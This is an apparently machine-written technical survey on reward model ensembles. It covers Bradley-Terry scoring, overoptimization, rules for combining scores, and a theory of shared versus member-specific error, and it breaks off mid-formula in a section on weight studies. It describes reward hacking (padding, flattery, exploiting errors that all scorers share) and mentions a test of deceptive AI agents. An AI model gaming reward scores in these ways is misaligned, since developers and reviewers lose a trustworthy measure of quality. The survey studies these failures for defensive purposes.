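# Whether reward model ensembles stay diverse enough to flag their own errors

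## How a group of reward models is meant to flag its own errors

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating the response. Developers train it on choices that people or other AI systems have made between pairs of responses. They then use its scores in place of those judges, because training a language model takes far more judgments than people could give. They can also use the scores to rank several draft answers to a question and show the user only the highest-scoring one.

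A developer can't tell from a single reward score how reliable it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes how training pushes the language model towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, while the training algorithm still treats every score as equally reliable. One remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. If the models give the same response widely different scores, at least some of them must be wrong, and the developer can lower the reward or ask a person to judge the response. This depends on the models making different mistakes. If they all overrate the same bad answer, their scores agree and the developer gets no warning.

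### From comparisons to scores

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade one answer on an absolute scale. A labeler therefore sees a prompt x with two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, links these picks to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

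If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compared this scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the choices labelers made.

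The network is normally a language model pretrained to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, then continue training on the comparisons. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the labeling needed. It also means that most of what a reward model can recognize in a text comes from pretraining.

### Optimizing against the score

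The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes the answers that reach the user without changing the language model. Researchers measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as one probability distribution moves away from another. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This limit is about 1.8 for 16 draws and 8.4 for 12,500, so each further unit takes many more samples than the last.

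Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which this literature calls the policy. The algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well, and a penalty holds the policy near its starting point. The goal is to maximize

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model).

The best possible policy under this goal multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β = 0.1, one undeserved extra point makes a response about 22,000 times as likely as an otherwise equal one. Training runs stop well short of that optimum, but the formula shows how strongly the method can magnify a scoring error.

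Both methods select for high scores, and a high score can come from a good answer or from a mistake in the scorer. Mistakes become more common as optimization goes on, because the training comparisons stay fixed while the responses move away from them. Reward models can be weak even on material that developers would expect them to handle. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites a strong reward model of the time that chose correctly in 46.6% of cases, below the 50% expected from chance, on a hard test involving small content changes and misleading style.

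Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting such errors instead of by giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists padding and flattery among its usual forms, and finds the same weakness where an AI judge or an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, supplies the reward. Each of these measures only part of what developers want, and strong optimization exploits the parts left unmeasured.

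Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned score still rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for endless human labels. They let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, play the part of human judgment. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models and then optimized against those. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

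gold score = d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence,

and a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), after which more optimization does harm. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They fitted a new law, which also accounts for the amount of preference data, and it explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

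The KL penalty is the standard way to limit over-optimization, but it depends only on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, it worked much like stopping early: the policy reached the same gold score at a given distance with or without the penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a developer wants the policy to move far from its start wherever the improvement is real. That requires a signal that distinguishes sound reward scores from unsound ones.

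### Putting the scores on one scale

Scores from several reward models are comparable only if a given score means the same thing in each model, and Bradley-Terry training does not ensure this. The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Each model in the ensemble can therefore end up with its own constant for each prompt.

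If one member of a five-model ensemble scores every response to a prompt five points lower than the others do, its score will always be the lowest, and a rule that takes the minimum will ignore the other four models. The spread of scores can also mislead. Xu and colleagues note that a large variance may mean real doubt, or only that the members have reached equivalent solutions with different constants.

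Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, which determines the constant. Gao and colleagues shift each model's scores so that the starting policy's responses average zero, which removes a general offset between models but not one that varies from prompt to prompt. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by training a model that reads both responses together and predicts the difference directly.

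Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, checked how much of the spread in scores comes from constant offsets between models. They trained ten scoring layers on top of one frozen language model, Gemma-2B, and found that the variance of the ten scores for the same response ran from about 3 to 14. Subtracting the rejected response's score from the preferred one's cancels any constant offset, but the variance remained substantial, so offsets don't explain all of the spread. The check does not rule out differences in scale. Two layers could rank every pair identically and still show variance because one's score gaps are twice as wide.

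### Combining the scores

Once the scores are comparable, a developer has to combine them into one reward. The mean is the usual starting point. It shrinks errors that only one member makes, but a large enough error still raises it, whereas the median ignores a single outlier.

More cautious rules lower the reward when members disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested two of them. The first uses the lowest reward any member gives, on the reasoning that the ensemble won't overrate a response if at least one member doesn't. The second subtracts a weighted variance from the mean, and a weight of 0.5 worked best in the paper's best-of-n runs. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead.

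In a hypothetical example of what these rules can do, five members score two responses, A and B, that people would judge equally bad. Every member would score a decent response to the same prompt at about 1.0.

- Response A scores 2.1, −0.4, 0.3, −0.9 and 0.1. The mean is 0.24 and the standard deviation 1.02.
- Response B scores 1.8, 1.9, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.8. The mean is 1.84 and the standard deviation 0.10.

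| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.24 | 1.84 |
| Median | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| Minimum | −0.90 | 1.70 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.78 | 1.74 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.28 | 1.83 |

A developer who had only the first member would have chosen A over the decent response. With the full ensemble, A loses under every rule in the table, and the wide spread of its scores flags it for attention. B still beats the decent response under all five rules, and a developer looking for disagreement would rank its score among the safest in the batch. All the members overrate B, so averaging cannot remove the error and the spread does not show it. Eisenstein and colleagues found cases like B, in which every member of their ensembles scored a reward hack highly.

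Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three of the rules are versions of one formula,

reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β) over the members).

A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the mean. A developer who chooses a rule is therefore assuming a shape for the members' errors and deciding how cautious to be. The variance rule can also overshoot, since a weight above about 1.1 would give response A a reward below every member's score.

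Variance estimates are less precise when the ensemble is small. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical relative error of about 71%, even when the scores follow a bell curve. Both Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues normally used five members.

### What disagreement is supposed to measure

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, from randomness in the labels, known as aleatoric uncertainty. Label uncertainty is large in this field, where Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%.

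Disagreement between ensemble members is meant to distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more labels can reduce, from the uncertainty of a choice that is simply close. If all five members of an ensemble give y₁ a 50% chance of beating y₂, they agree that the choice is a toss-up, and one more label would add little information. If two members give 95% and three give 20%, the average is again 50%, but the members have learned different things from the same task, and a label would help decide between them.

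Developers put it to three uses.

The cautious combining rules directly lower the reward of responses with uncertain scores. Banerjee and colleagues instead multiply the KL penalty by the variance, which penalises the policy more for moving towards those responses. A harsher method is to discard them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) train a language model on ratings from two AI judges and cancel the effect of any response on which the ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale. This removed about 5% of responses in one of their set-ups.

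Disagreement within an ensemble can be used to choose which comparisons to ask people about. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. They generated many pairs of short clips and sent people the pairs on which the members' predictions varied most. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) applies the idea to whole prompts. The language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each member's top-scoring response counts as its vote. Prompts with scattered votes go to an expensive judge, though the experiments use a separate reward model in that role. When the votes agree, the ensemble supplies the label. A separate filter drops pairs for which the members' average prediction is close to even, because those labels are uncertain.

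Response B shows the risk in that division of labor. If every member ranks B first, no outside judge sees the prompt, and the language model trains with B labeled as the winner. Singhal and colleagues keep such labels out of the reward models' training data, so the ensemble doesn't reinforce its own mistakes, but the language model still learns them.

**Sending cases to human review.** *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deceptive behavior in AI agents, collects three automated verdicts on each record and flags the record for human review when the verdicts differ. The verdicts come from repeated judgments rather than separate reward models, but the same rule can be applied to an ensemble. Xu and colleagues use a single model's uncertainty estimate to decide which comparisons to send to a stronger, slower AI judge. They select for epistemic uncertainty because a better judge can do little about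 a pair on which people disagree.

A missed error lowers quality somewhat in the first of these uses, but it can do more harm in the third, because the reviewer looks elsewhere when the members agree.

### Where the members can differ

Identical members would never disagree, so a developer has to make them differ in some way. The options below are ordered roughly by how much of each member's training happens separately, from least to most.

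1. **The random final layer.** Each member starts with its own random scoring layer. In the cheapest version all members share one frozen language model underneath. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains small scoring networks in this way and uses the spread of their outputs to choose preference data.
2. **Data order.** Coste and colleagues trained every member on the same comparisons with a different random seed, which changed both the final layer and the order of the examples.
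3. **Data subset.** Gleave and Irving gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 at random for each member, so that a member learned from about half the data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) resamples the data for each of three copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then takes both the reward and the uncertainty signal from them.
4. **Adapter weights.** Each member gets its own low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, while the large model underneath stays fixed. The place of this option in the order is debatable, since an adapter leaves less room for change than training the whole network does.
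5. **Pretraining seed.** Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The seed determined the initial weights and the sample of text that each model saw.
6. **Base model family.** Members can come from different developers. Liu and colleagues paired judges that differ in vendor, size and training data, for example one of Google's Gemini models with one from DeepSeek.

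The first four options produce a fine-tune ensemble, whose members all start from one pretrained model. The fifth produces a pretrain ensemble, and the sixth a mixed-family ensemble. The fifth costs far more than the fourth because pretraining is the expensive part of building a language model. Mixing families avoids that cost if suitable models already exist, but it gives the developer less control over how the members differ.

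Any of these options will make the scores vary somewhat. Banerjee and colleagues got variation even from ten final layers on one frozen model. However, optimization favors the responses with the highest combined reward, including those that all members overrate. It is unclear whether the members' scores will vary enough on those responses to reveal the errors.

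## Theory: which errors disagreement can reveal

How far the scores spread on a bad response depends on how much of the error is shared by all ensemble members. A simple model makes this exact by splitting each member's error into a shared part and an individual part, then calculating how each part affects the mean and spread of the scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026) work out this model for reward models and AI judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the source of most of the formulas below.

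### Splitting the error

Take a single prompt, and suppose the members' scores are already on one scale. For a given response, the score from member j is

score = q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the true quality of the response, c is the shared error and uⱼ is the member-specific error. All three vary from response to response. Suppose also that c and the uⱼ average zero over the responses the language model might give, and that they are independent of each other. The formula leaves out any constant that a member adds to every response to the prompt. Such constants can't change which response has the highest mean score, although they add to the spread if they differ between members.

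Averaging J members gives q + c + the average of the uⱼ. The member-specific errors partly cancel, so the variance of their average is only Var(u)/J. The shared error is the same in every score and does not shrink:

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

To get the disagreement, subtract the mean score from each member's score. True quality cancels, and so does the shared error. Only differences between the uⱼ remain, and the variance of the J scores has the expected value

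expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Let s² be the total error variance of one member, Var(c) + Var(u). Let r be the correlation between two members' errors, which here equals Var(c)/s². (In this section r is always a correlation, never a score.) Substituting gives

variance of the mean's error = s²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J),

expected disagreement = s²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J.

The two add up to s², so averaging reduces the error variance by exactly the expected disagreement among members. Both formulas also hold when the correlation differs between pairs of members, with r as the average over all pairs.

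The effective number of members, J/(1 + (J − 1)r), is the number of members with independent errors whose mean would be as reliable as the ensemble's. Survey statisticians have used the same correction since the 1960s for respondents who resemble one another. The table gives the values for five members with s² = 1.

| Average correlation r | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members | Ceiling on the effective number |
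|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.27 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

An ensemble whose members' errors have correlation r is equivalent to at most 1/r independent models, however many members it has. At r = 0.6, five reward models are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones, and a thousand would still be equivalent to fewer than 1.67. Averaging the five leaves 0.68 of a single model's error variance, and shared error accounts for 0.60 of that 0.68, or 88%.

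The mean becomes less reliable down the table while the disagreement falls, so a developer who reads low disagreement as a sign of safety would trust the worst of these ensembles most. Even knowing the disagreement exactly wouldn't determine the mean's error variance, because s² is also unknown. For example, five members with s² = 1 and r = 0.6 have a disagreement of 0.32, and their mean has an error variance of 0.68. Five members with s² = 0.4 and r = 0 have the same disagreement, but their mean has an error variance of 0.08.

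### The older identity behind the split

The link between disagreement and the gain from averaging is much older than language models. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for small networks that predict a number. For any single input,

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of the members' outputs.

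They called the last term the ambiguity. This version is an algebraic identity, so it needs no assumptions about correlation or normal distributions. If both responses in the earlier hypothetical example have a true quality of 0, the members' average squared error for response A, whose scores ran from −0.9 to 2.1, is 1.096. The variance is 1.038, which leaves a squared error of 0.058 for the mean score, so averaging removes 95% of the squared error. For response B, which every member scored at about 1.8, the average squared error is 3.396 and the variance is 0.010, so averaging removes only 0.3%.

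Krogh and Vedelsby saw from the identity that high disagreement guarantees a large average error among the members, but low disagreement doesn't guarantee a small one. The ensemble's squared error can't be negative, so the members' average error is at least as large as the ambiguity. Krogh and Vedelsby also noted that the networks in a strongly biased ensemble compute very similar functions, and so agree even on inputs far from the training data.

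Their own test was a favorable case because nothing in the setup pushed all the networks towards the same wrong answer. Five networks learned a square wave, a function of one variable that jumps between two levels. At each step, the experimenters picked the input with the highest ambiguity among 800 random ones and added it to the training data. The ensemble learned faster this way than with random inputs, and the ambiguity followed the error closely, though not perfectly. All five networks had trouble near the jumps, but they made different errors there.

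The identity holds only for squared error and a plain or weighted mean, as Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. It is therefore not a general argument for ensembles, though it has often been used as one, and a developer who takes the minimum or median of the scores gets no guarantee from it. The paper proves similar decompositions for other measures of error, including the cross-entropy loss used in Bradley-Terry training. The decomposition for that loss applies when members are combined by a rescaled geometric mean of their predicted probabilities, which for two responses amounts to averaging their score differences. Averaging scores is thus a natural choice for reward models under this theory too.

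Wood and colleagues also argue against maximizing diversity for its own sake. Their decomposition subtracts diversity from the members' average bias and variance, but changes to training that raise diversity usually raise bias and variance too. If five reward models were made to disagree by making each one less accurate, their ambiguity and average error would both be large, and their mean score could be no more accurate than before.

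### Why the scores can't reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no cleverer use of the scores gets around the problem. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each response. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

(q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + c + uⱼ.

Every score is the same as before. So is anything a developer could compute from the scores, such as their variance, the correlations between members or a grouping of members by similarity. Yet the shared error has changed from c to c − h, and h can be as large as one likes. (The proof requires h to average zero over the possible responses, but that only keeps constants out of the error term.)

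Suppose five reward models all give two extra points to responses written in a confident tone. The models are right if people value that tone at two points. If people don't care about tone, the models share a two-point error that a language model can exploit, but their scores are the same as if they were right.

Adding members doesn't help if they also reward tone. A sixth model that ignored tone would disagree with the other five, which is useful, but the scores would not show which side was right, and averaging or voting would favor the five.

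A developer can get past the limit with extra assumptions or extra evidence. CARE, a method that Afrin and Shihab cite, uses extra assumptions. It models the judges' scores as a mixture of hidden quality and hidden shared influences, and it can recover both without human labels if the assumed structure is correct. The scores can't fully confirm that structure, for the reason just given. Extra evidence comes from comparing the members with something outside the ensemble.

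### Measuring shared error with two outside checks

An outside check has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab call it an anchor, and write its rating as q + η, where η is the anchor's error. Subtracting this rating from a member's score gives a measured error of

c − η + uⱼ.

The anchor's error now appears in every member's measured error. If η is independent of the members' errors and has variance τ², the audit overestimates the error variance of the mean by τ². This excess is indistinguishable from shared error, so a single noisy anchor can make the errors of a sound ensemble look highly correlated. The disagreement between members doesn't change, so it can't reveal the problem.

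The opposite mistake is also possible. If the anchor is another reward model with the same bias toward a confident tone, then η contains part of c, and the subtraction removes that part. The audit would then miss the error it was meant to find.

Their remedy uses two anchors. Let e be the error of the mean score, and let η₁ and η₂ be the anchors' errors. The developer measures the mean's error once against each anchor, multiplies the two results for each response and averages the products. With all errors centered on zero, this average is

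Var(e) − Cov(e, η₁) − Cov(e, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

The first term is the one the developer wants to know. The other three are zero if neither anchor's error is correlated with the ensemble's or with the other anchor's. These are strong conditions. If both anchors had the members' shared error in full, the expression would reduce to Var(u)/J, which leaves out the shared error entirely. Differences between prompts can also distort the result, so Afrin and Shihab use the difference between two responses to the same prompt.

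They checked the algebra on simulated errors for four members with a correlation of 0.5, where the true variance was 0.625. As the anchor noise τ² rose from 0 to 1, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623. The simulation guaranteed the method's conditions, so this result confirms that the method works when they hold but does not show how often real anchors meet them.

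The most plausible pair of anchors is two of different kinds. For a math problem, a developer could combine an answer key with a separate judge model, and the key has no error if only correctness matters. Two language models from related sources would be a poor choice, even if they have different names. For essays or advice, which have no answer key, a developer could use two people drawn at random from the population whose average judgment defines quality. They would meet the conditions because their individual tastes are independent noise around that average, but every response would need two human ratings.

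Another obstacle is the number of ratings required. Afrin and Shihab derive a guaranteed upper limit on the variance that includes a margin for sampling error. With scores between 0 and 1 and 80 response pairs, the margin is about 0.61. Shrinking it to 0.017, the typical variance they estimated on real reward models, would take about 100,000 pairs.

### What search adds

An average error can look harmless and still do damage, because optimization doesn't pick responses at random. In best-of-n with K candidates ranked by their mean score, the winner is likely to be one that the ensemble overrates. Let v be the variance of the mean's error. If large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, then the expected overstatement, meaning the winner's score minus its true quality, satisfies

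expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K),

plus any constant that the ensemble adds to all responses to the prompt.

The chance that a single response has an error above t is at most e^(−t²/2v), so the chance that at least one of K responses has such an error is at most K·e^(−t²/2v), even if the errors are not independent. This bound falls to 1 at t = √(2v ln K) and shrinks quickly as t increases further, so errors much larger than √(2v ln K) are unlikely among the K responses.

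With s² = 1, five members and 32 candidates, the bound is 1.18 for r = 0 and 2.17 for r = 0.6. Adding members without limit at r = 0.6 would lower the bound only to 2.04. With five members and independent errors, the bound would not reach 2.17 until there were 131,072 candidates. Correlation matters so much because the bound depends directly on v but only on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

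Afrin and Shihab prove a similar bound on the developer's loss. On average, the true quality of the chosen response is at most 2√(2v ln K) below that of the best candidate. Both bounds are worst-case limits. In simulations with normally distributed errors across 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss never exceeded 12% of its bound.

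In that simulated setting, true quality varies as much as one member's error does, and the best of 32 candidates is on average 2.07 points above the mean quality. Five members with independent errors pick a response with an average quality of 1.89 and overstate it by 0.38. When their errors are correlated at r = 0.6, they pick one with an average quality of 1.60 and overstate it by 1.09. The correlation lowers true quality by 0.29 points but nearly triples the overstatement, so it distorts the developer's estimate of quality much more than it reduces quality itself.

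This model leaves out the worst part of overoptimization, the eventual fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues found. With normally distributed errors of constant size, true quality keeps rising as K grows, but more slowly than the score. For it to fall, very large errors must be more common than very large gains in quality, or the errors must grow as the policy moves away from the reward models' training data. Afrin and Shihab extend their bounds to searches in which each new candidate depends on earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centered on zero and large errors stay just as rare after every step. They warn that repeated training of a policy can break this condition.

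### What a disagreement penalty selects

With a disagreement penalty, the reward in this model becomes

q + c + (average of the uⱼ) − penalty,

where the penalty depends only on the uⱼ. It can't lower the reward of a response for having a large shared error. Of two responses with the same mean score, the penalized rule prefers the one on which the members agree. If that response is overrated, the members are wrong about it together.

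We can add a third response, C, to the earlier example. It is correct but unusual and has a true quality of 2.0. The members disagree, scoring it 2.9, 1.2, 2.4, 1.4 and 2.1, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.63. The table compares it with response B.

| Rule | Reward for B (true quality 0) | Reward for C (true quality 2.0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.84 | 2.00 | C |
| Median | 1.80 | 2.10 | C |
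| Minimum | 1.70 | 1.20 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.74 | 1.37 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.83 | 1.80 | B |

All three cautious rules replace a good response with a bad one. The example shows only that this can happen. The rules also reject responses like A, which a single outlier member overrates.

The penalty helps overall only if the typical size of the errors differs between responses. If errors were normally distributed with the same variance and correlation for every response, the spread of the scores would be statistically independent of the error in their mean, and subtracting the spread would only add noise to the choice. But if the members are much less reliable on some responses than on others, the mean is likely to be further off where the spread is wide, which makes a penalty worthwhile.

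There is evidence that the spread differs between kinds of prompt. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models under identical conditions and measured the score gap between a preferred and a rejected response. On a scale from 1 to 20, the variance of this gap across the ten models averaged 2.37 for ordinary chat prompts and 0.09 for reasoning prompts. They also prove that the small policy changes least likely to make a policy worse are those that account for the variances and covariances of the reward errors. In a toy problem with three possible responses, the policy ended up worse than its starting point in 39% of cases when the variances were ignored and in 0.15% when they were used.

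The proof assumes that the observed reward is the true reward plus Gaussian noise with mean zero. An error that every training run makes violates this assumption because it doesn't average out over runs. It shifts the expected reward without adding to the variance. The result therefore supports using penalties against errors specific to individual ensemble members, but not against errors they all share.

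Afrin and Shihab likewise argue that filtering out responses with high disagreement can remove the hard cases on which members make separate mistakes and keep those on which all of them are confidently wrong. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system that ranks lists of items for users. The system trains its reward models on different parts of the data stream and subtracts a disagreement penalty, but the paper acknowledges that bias shared by all the members remains uncorrected.

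The disagreement penalty can become less useful as optimization continues. It lowers the reward for responses that the ensemble members score very differently, so the policy moves away from them. The remaining high-scoring responses are either good or overrated by all the members, and disagreement does little to help the developer tell them apart.

### A theorem in favor of ensembles

One recent proof seems to contradict much of this. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking, and that the remaining harm goes to zero as members are added. The true reward of a language model optimized against the mean of n reward models approaches that of one optimized against the perfect reward. The guaranteed gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many members would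 halve it.

The proof has two steps. The researchers first show that the loss in true reward is at most a constant times the typical distance between the mean score and the true reward. Typical distance here means the root of the average squared error over the starting model's responses. They then show that this distance shrinks as members are added. Writing Δᵢ for the error of member i, the expected squared error of the mean is

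(1/n²) × the sum, over all pairs i and j, of the expected product Δᵢ × Δⱼ.

The sum has n terms that pair a member with itself and n² − n terms that pair two different members. The theorem assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution, such as separate training runs, and that the average over all possible draws equals the true reward. Under these assumptions, every term that pairs two different members is zero, which leaves σ²/n, where σ² is the expected squared error of one member. The square root of σ²/n gives the 1/√n.

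Now suppose the average draw misses the true reward by some amount b that varies from response to response. The terms with two different members no longer vanish. Each equals the average of b², and the expected squared error of the mean becomes

average of b² + (σ² − average of b²)/n.

This is the earlier formula for the variance of the mean's error, with b replacing the shared error. If σ² = 1 and the average of b² is 0.6, five members reduce the typical distance from 1 to 0.82, and no number of members reduces it below 0.77. The theorem covers the case r = 0, where the error also goes to zero in Afrin and Shihab's formulas. The two papers agree on the mathematics but make different assumptions about the members.

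Members that start from one pretrained model seem unable to satisfy both of the theorem's assumptions. If the draws are fine-tuning runs on that model, they can be independent, but their average includes any errors the pretrained model causes in all of them. If the draws include the pretraining, the average may be closer to the truth, but members that share a pretrained model are not independent draws. Pretraining each member separately removes this conflict, but all the members still learn from human choices. If the labelers consistently preferred longer answers, those answers would also score higher on average over every possible training run.

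Monteiro Paes and colleagues list the missing bias as a limitation and leave it to future research. They also describe how large errors can arise even with perfect training. If labelers compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals, the data doesn't determine how the two groups compare, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on score differences within a pair. A reward model could rate every refusal ten points too high and still fit the data perfectly. If this gap varied randomly across members, they would disagree about it and averaging would help, but if they inherited it from their common starting model, they would all have the same gap.

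Even with both assumptions, the guarantee is too loose to determine how many members are enough. Its constant grows very fast as the KL penalty β shrinks. For rewards between −1 and 1, the proof allows a multiplier of e^(2/β)/β, which is about 5 billion at β = 0.1. The proof's alternative multiplier, based on the probability of the starting model's least likely response, is even larger for long texts. The theorem shows that the gap eventually closes as the ensemble grows, but it gives no useful bound on the gap for an ensemble of five.

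Some work on the minimum rule also assumes independent members. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) concerns a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It derives a reward from each of several trained language models, treats these rewards as independent estimates of the true reward, and optimizes against the lowest. A bad response is unlikely to get a high score from every estimate if their errors are independent, but an error shared by all the estimates is also present in the lowest one.

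## Weight studies: why copies of one pretrained model end up alike

The theory doesn't establish how much error the members of a real ensemble share. Some researchers have looked for evidence in the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes. They train the same network several times, compare the resulting weights, and check whether the copies also behave alike. Most of these studies used image classifiers or fairly small language models, so their results apply to reward models only by analogy.

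Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits its data. Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one point for every possible setting of the weights. Training moves downhill from its starting point into a low region, or basin. A large network's landscape has many basins, and two networks in different basins can fit the training data equally well but produce different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

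### Random starts lead to different solutions

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) studied why ensembles work so well when their members differ only in random seed. They trained three image networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and repeated some of the tests on two harder image collections. For each pair of trained networks, they measured the angle between the two sets of weights and the share of test images that the two networks labeled differently.

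Networks with different random starts ended up with nearly perpendicular weights, but this alone means little because random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their predictions are more informative, and networks from separate starts disagreed far more often than snapshots from a single training run did. The researchers also made variants of a finished network, for example by moving its weights in random directions or switching off some of its units. Some variants were far from the original in weight space but still made similar predictions.

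The difference was also large on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues showed the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and measured how far the members' predicted probabilities diverged. The divergence was 0.384 for independently trained networks, 0.153 for snapshots from one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for the variants.

Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples separately. Both produced disagreement, but the starting weights had the larger effect. A fine-tune ensemble loses most of the disagreement that comes from starting weights, because its members share all of them except those of the new scoring layer.

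Networks trained from independent starts still share some errors. If two networks with 64% accuracy on ten classes made unrelated mistakes, they would give different labels to about 58% of the images. At every size, the real pairs disagreed less often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. Some images are hard for any network, and all the networks learned from the same examples.

### A pretrained start keeps the copies together

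In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) made the comparison most relevant to ensembles of fine-tuned models. They took an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and fine-tuned copies of it on chest X-rays, clip art, photographs of objects and quick sketches. They also trained copies from random weights on the same tasks.

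Two pretrained copies ended up much closer together than two copies trained from scratch. On clip art, the distance between their weights was 178, compared with 822 for the copies trained from scratch. The pretrained copies also had more similar internal features. On X-rays, their similarity score in an early group of layers was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for the copies trained from scratch. In the last group, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04, so the pretrained copies had moved apart most near the output.

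Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model seem to end up close together because pretraining has already brought the weights into a loss basin that fine-tuning rarely leaves. Sharing a starting point isn't enough by itself, because two copies that began from identical random weights still ended in separate basins.

Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that pretrained copies also make similar mistakes. Their X-ray results support this. For each of the five conditions the networks had to detect, the pretrained pair disagreed on 16 to 32% fewer images than the pair trained from scratch. The clip-art results are less clear. The table gives their counts and the error correlations those counts imply for a test set of about 14,600 images.

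| Pair of networks (clip art) | Both wrong | Only one right | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pretrained | 3,165 | 1,203 | 0.78 |
| Two from scratch | 5,359 | 1,631 | 0.77 |
| One of each | 3,263 | 3,461 | 0.52 |

The pretrained pair disagreed on fewer images than the pair trained from scratch, but it was also much more accurate, at about 74% against 58%. Its errors were hardly more correlated than the other pair's. This measure may miss a difference, though, because it counts two wrong answers as a shared mistake even if the networks chose different labels from the 345 available. The mixed pair had the lowest correlation, but it could not have exceeded about 0.69 because the two networks differed in accuracy.

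Weight distance predicted these results poorly. On X-rays, pretraining reduced the distance only from 255 to 200, yet the networks disagreed clearly less often. On clip art, it cut the distance by more than three quarters but barely changed the error correlation. With so few pairs, this could be chance, but it is a reason not to infer shared errors from distance alone.

### Testing for a shared basin

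The usual test for a shared basin is to mix the weights of two networks. If w₁ and w₂ are the two sets of weights, then

w(λ) = (1 − λ)w₁ + λw₂

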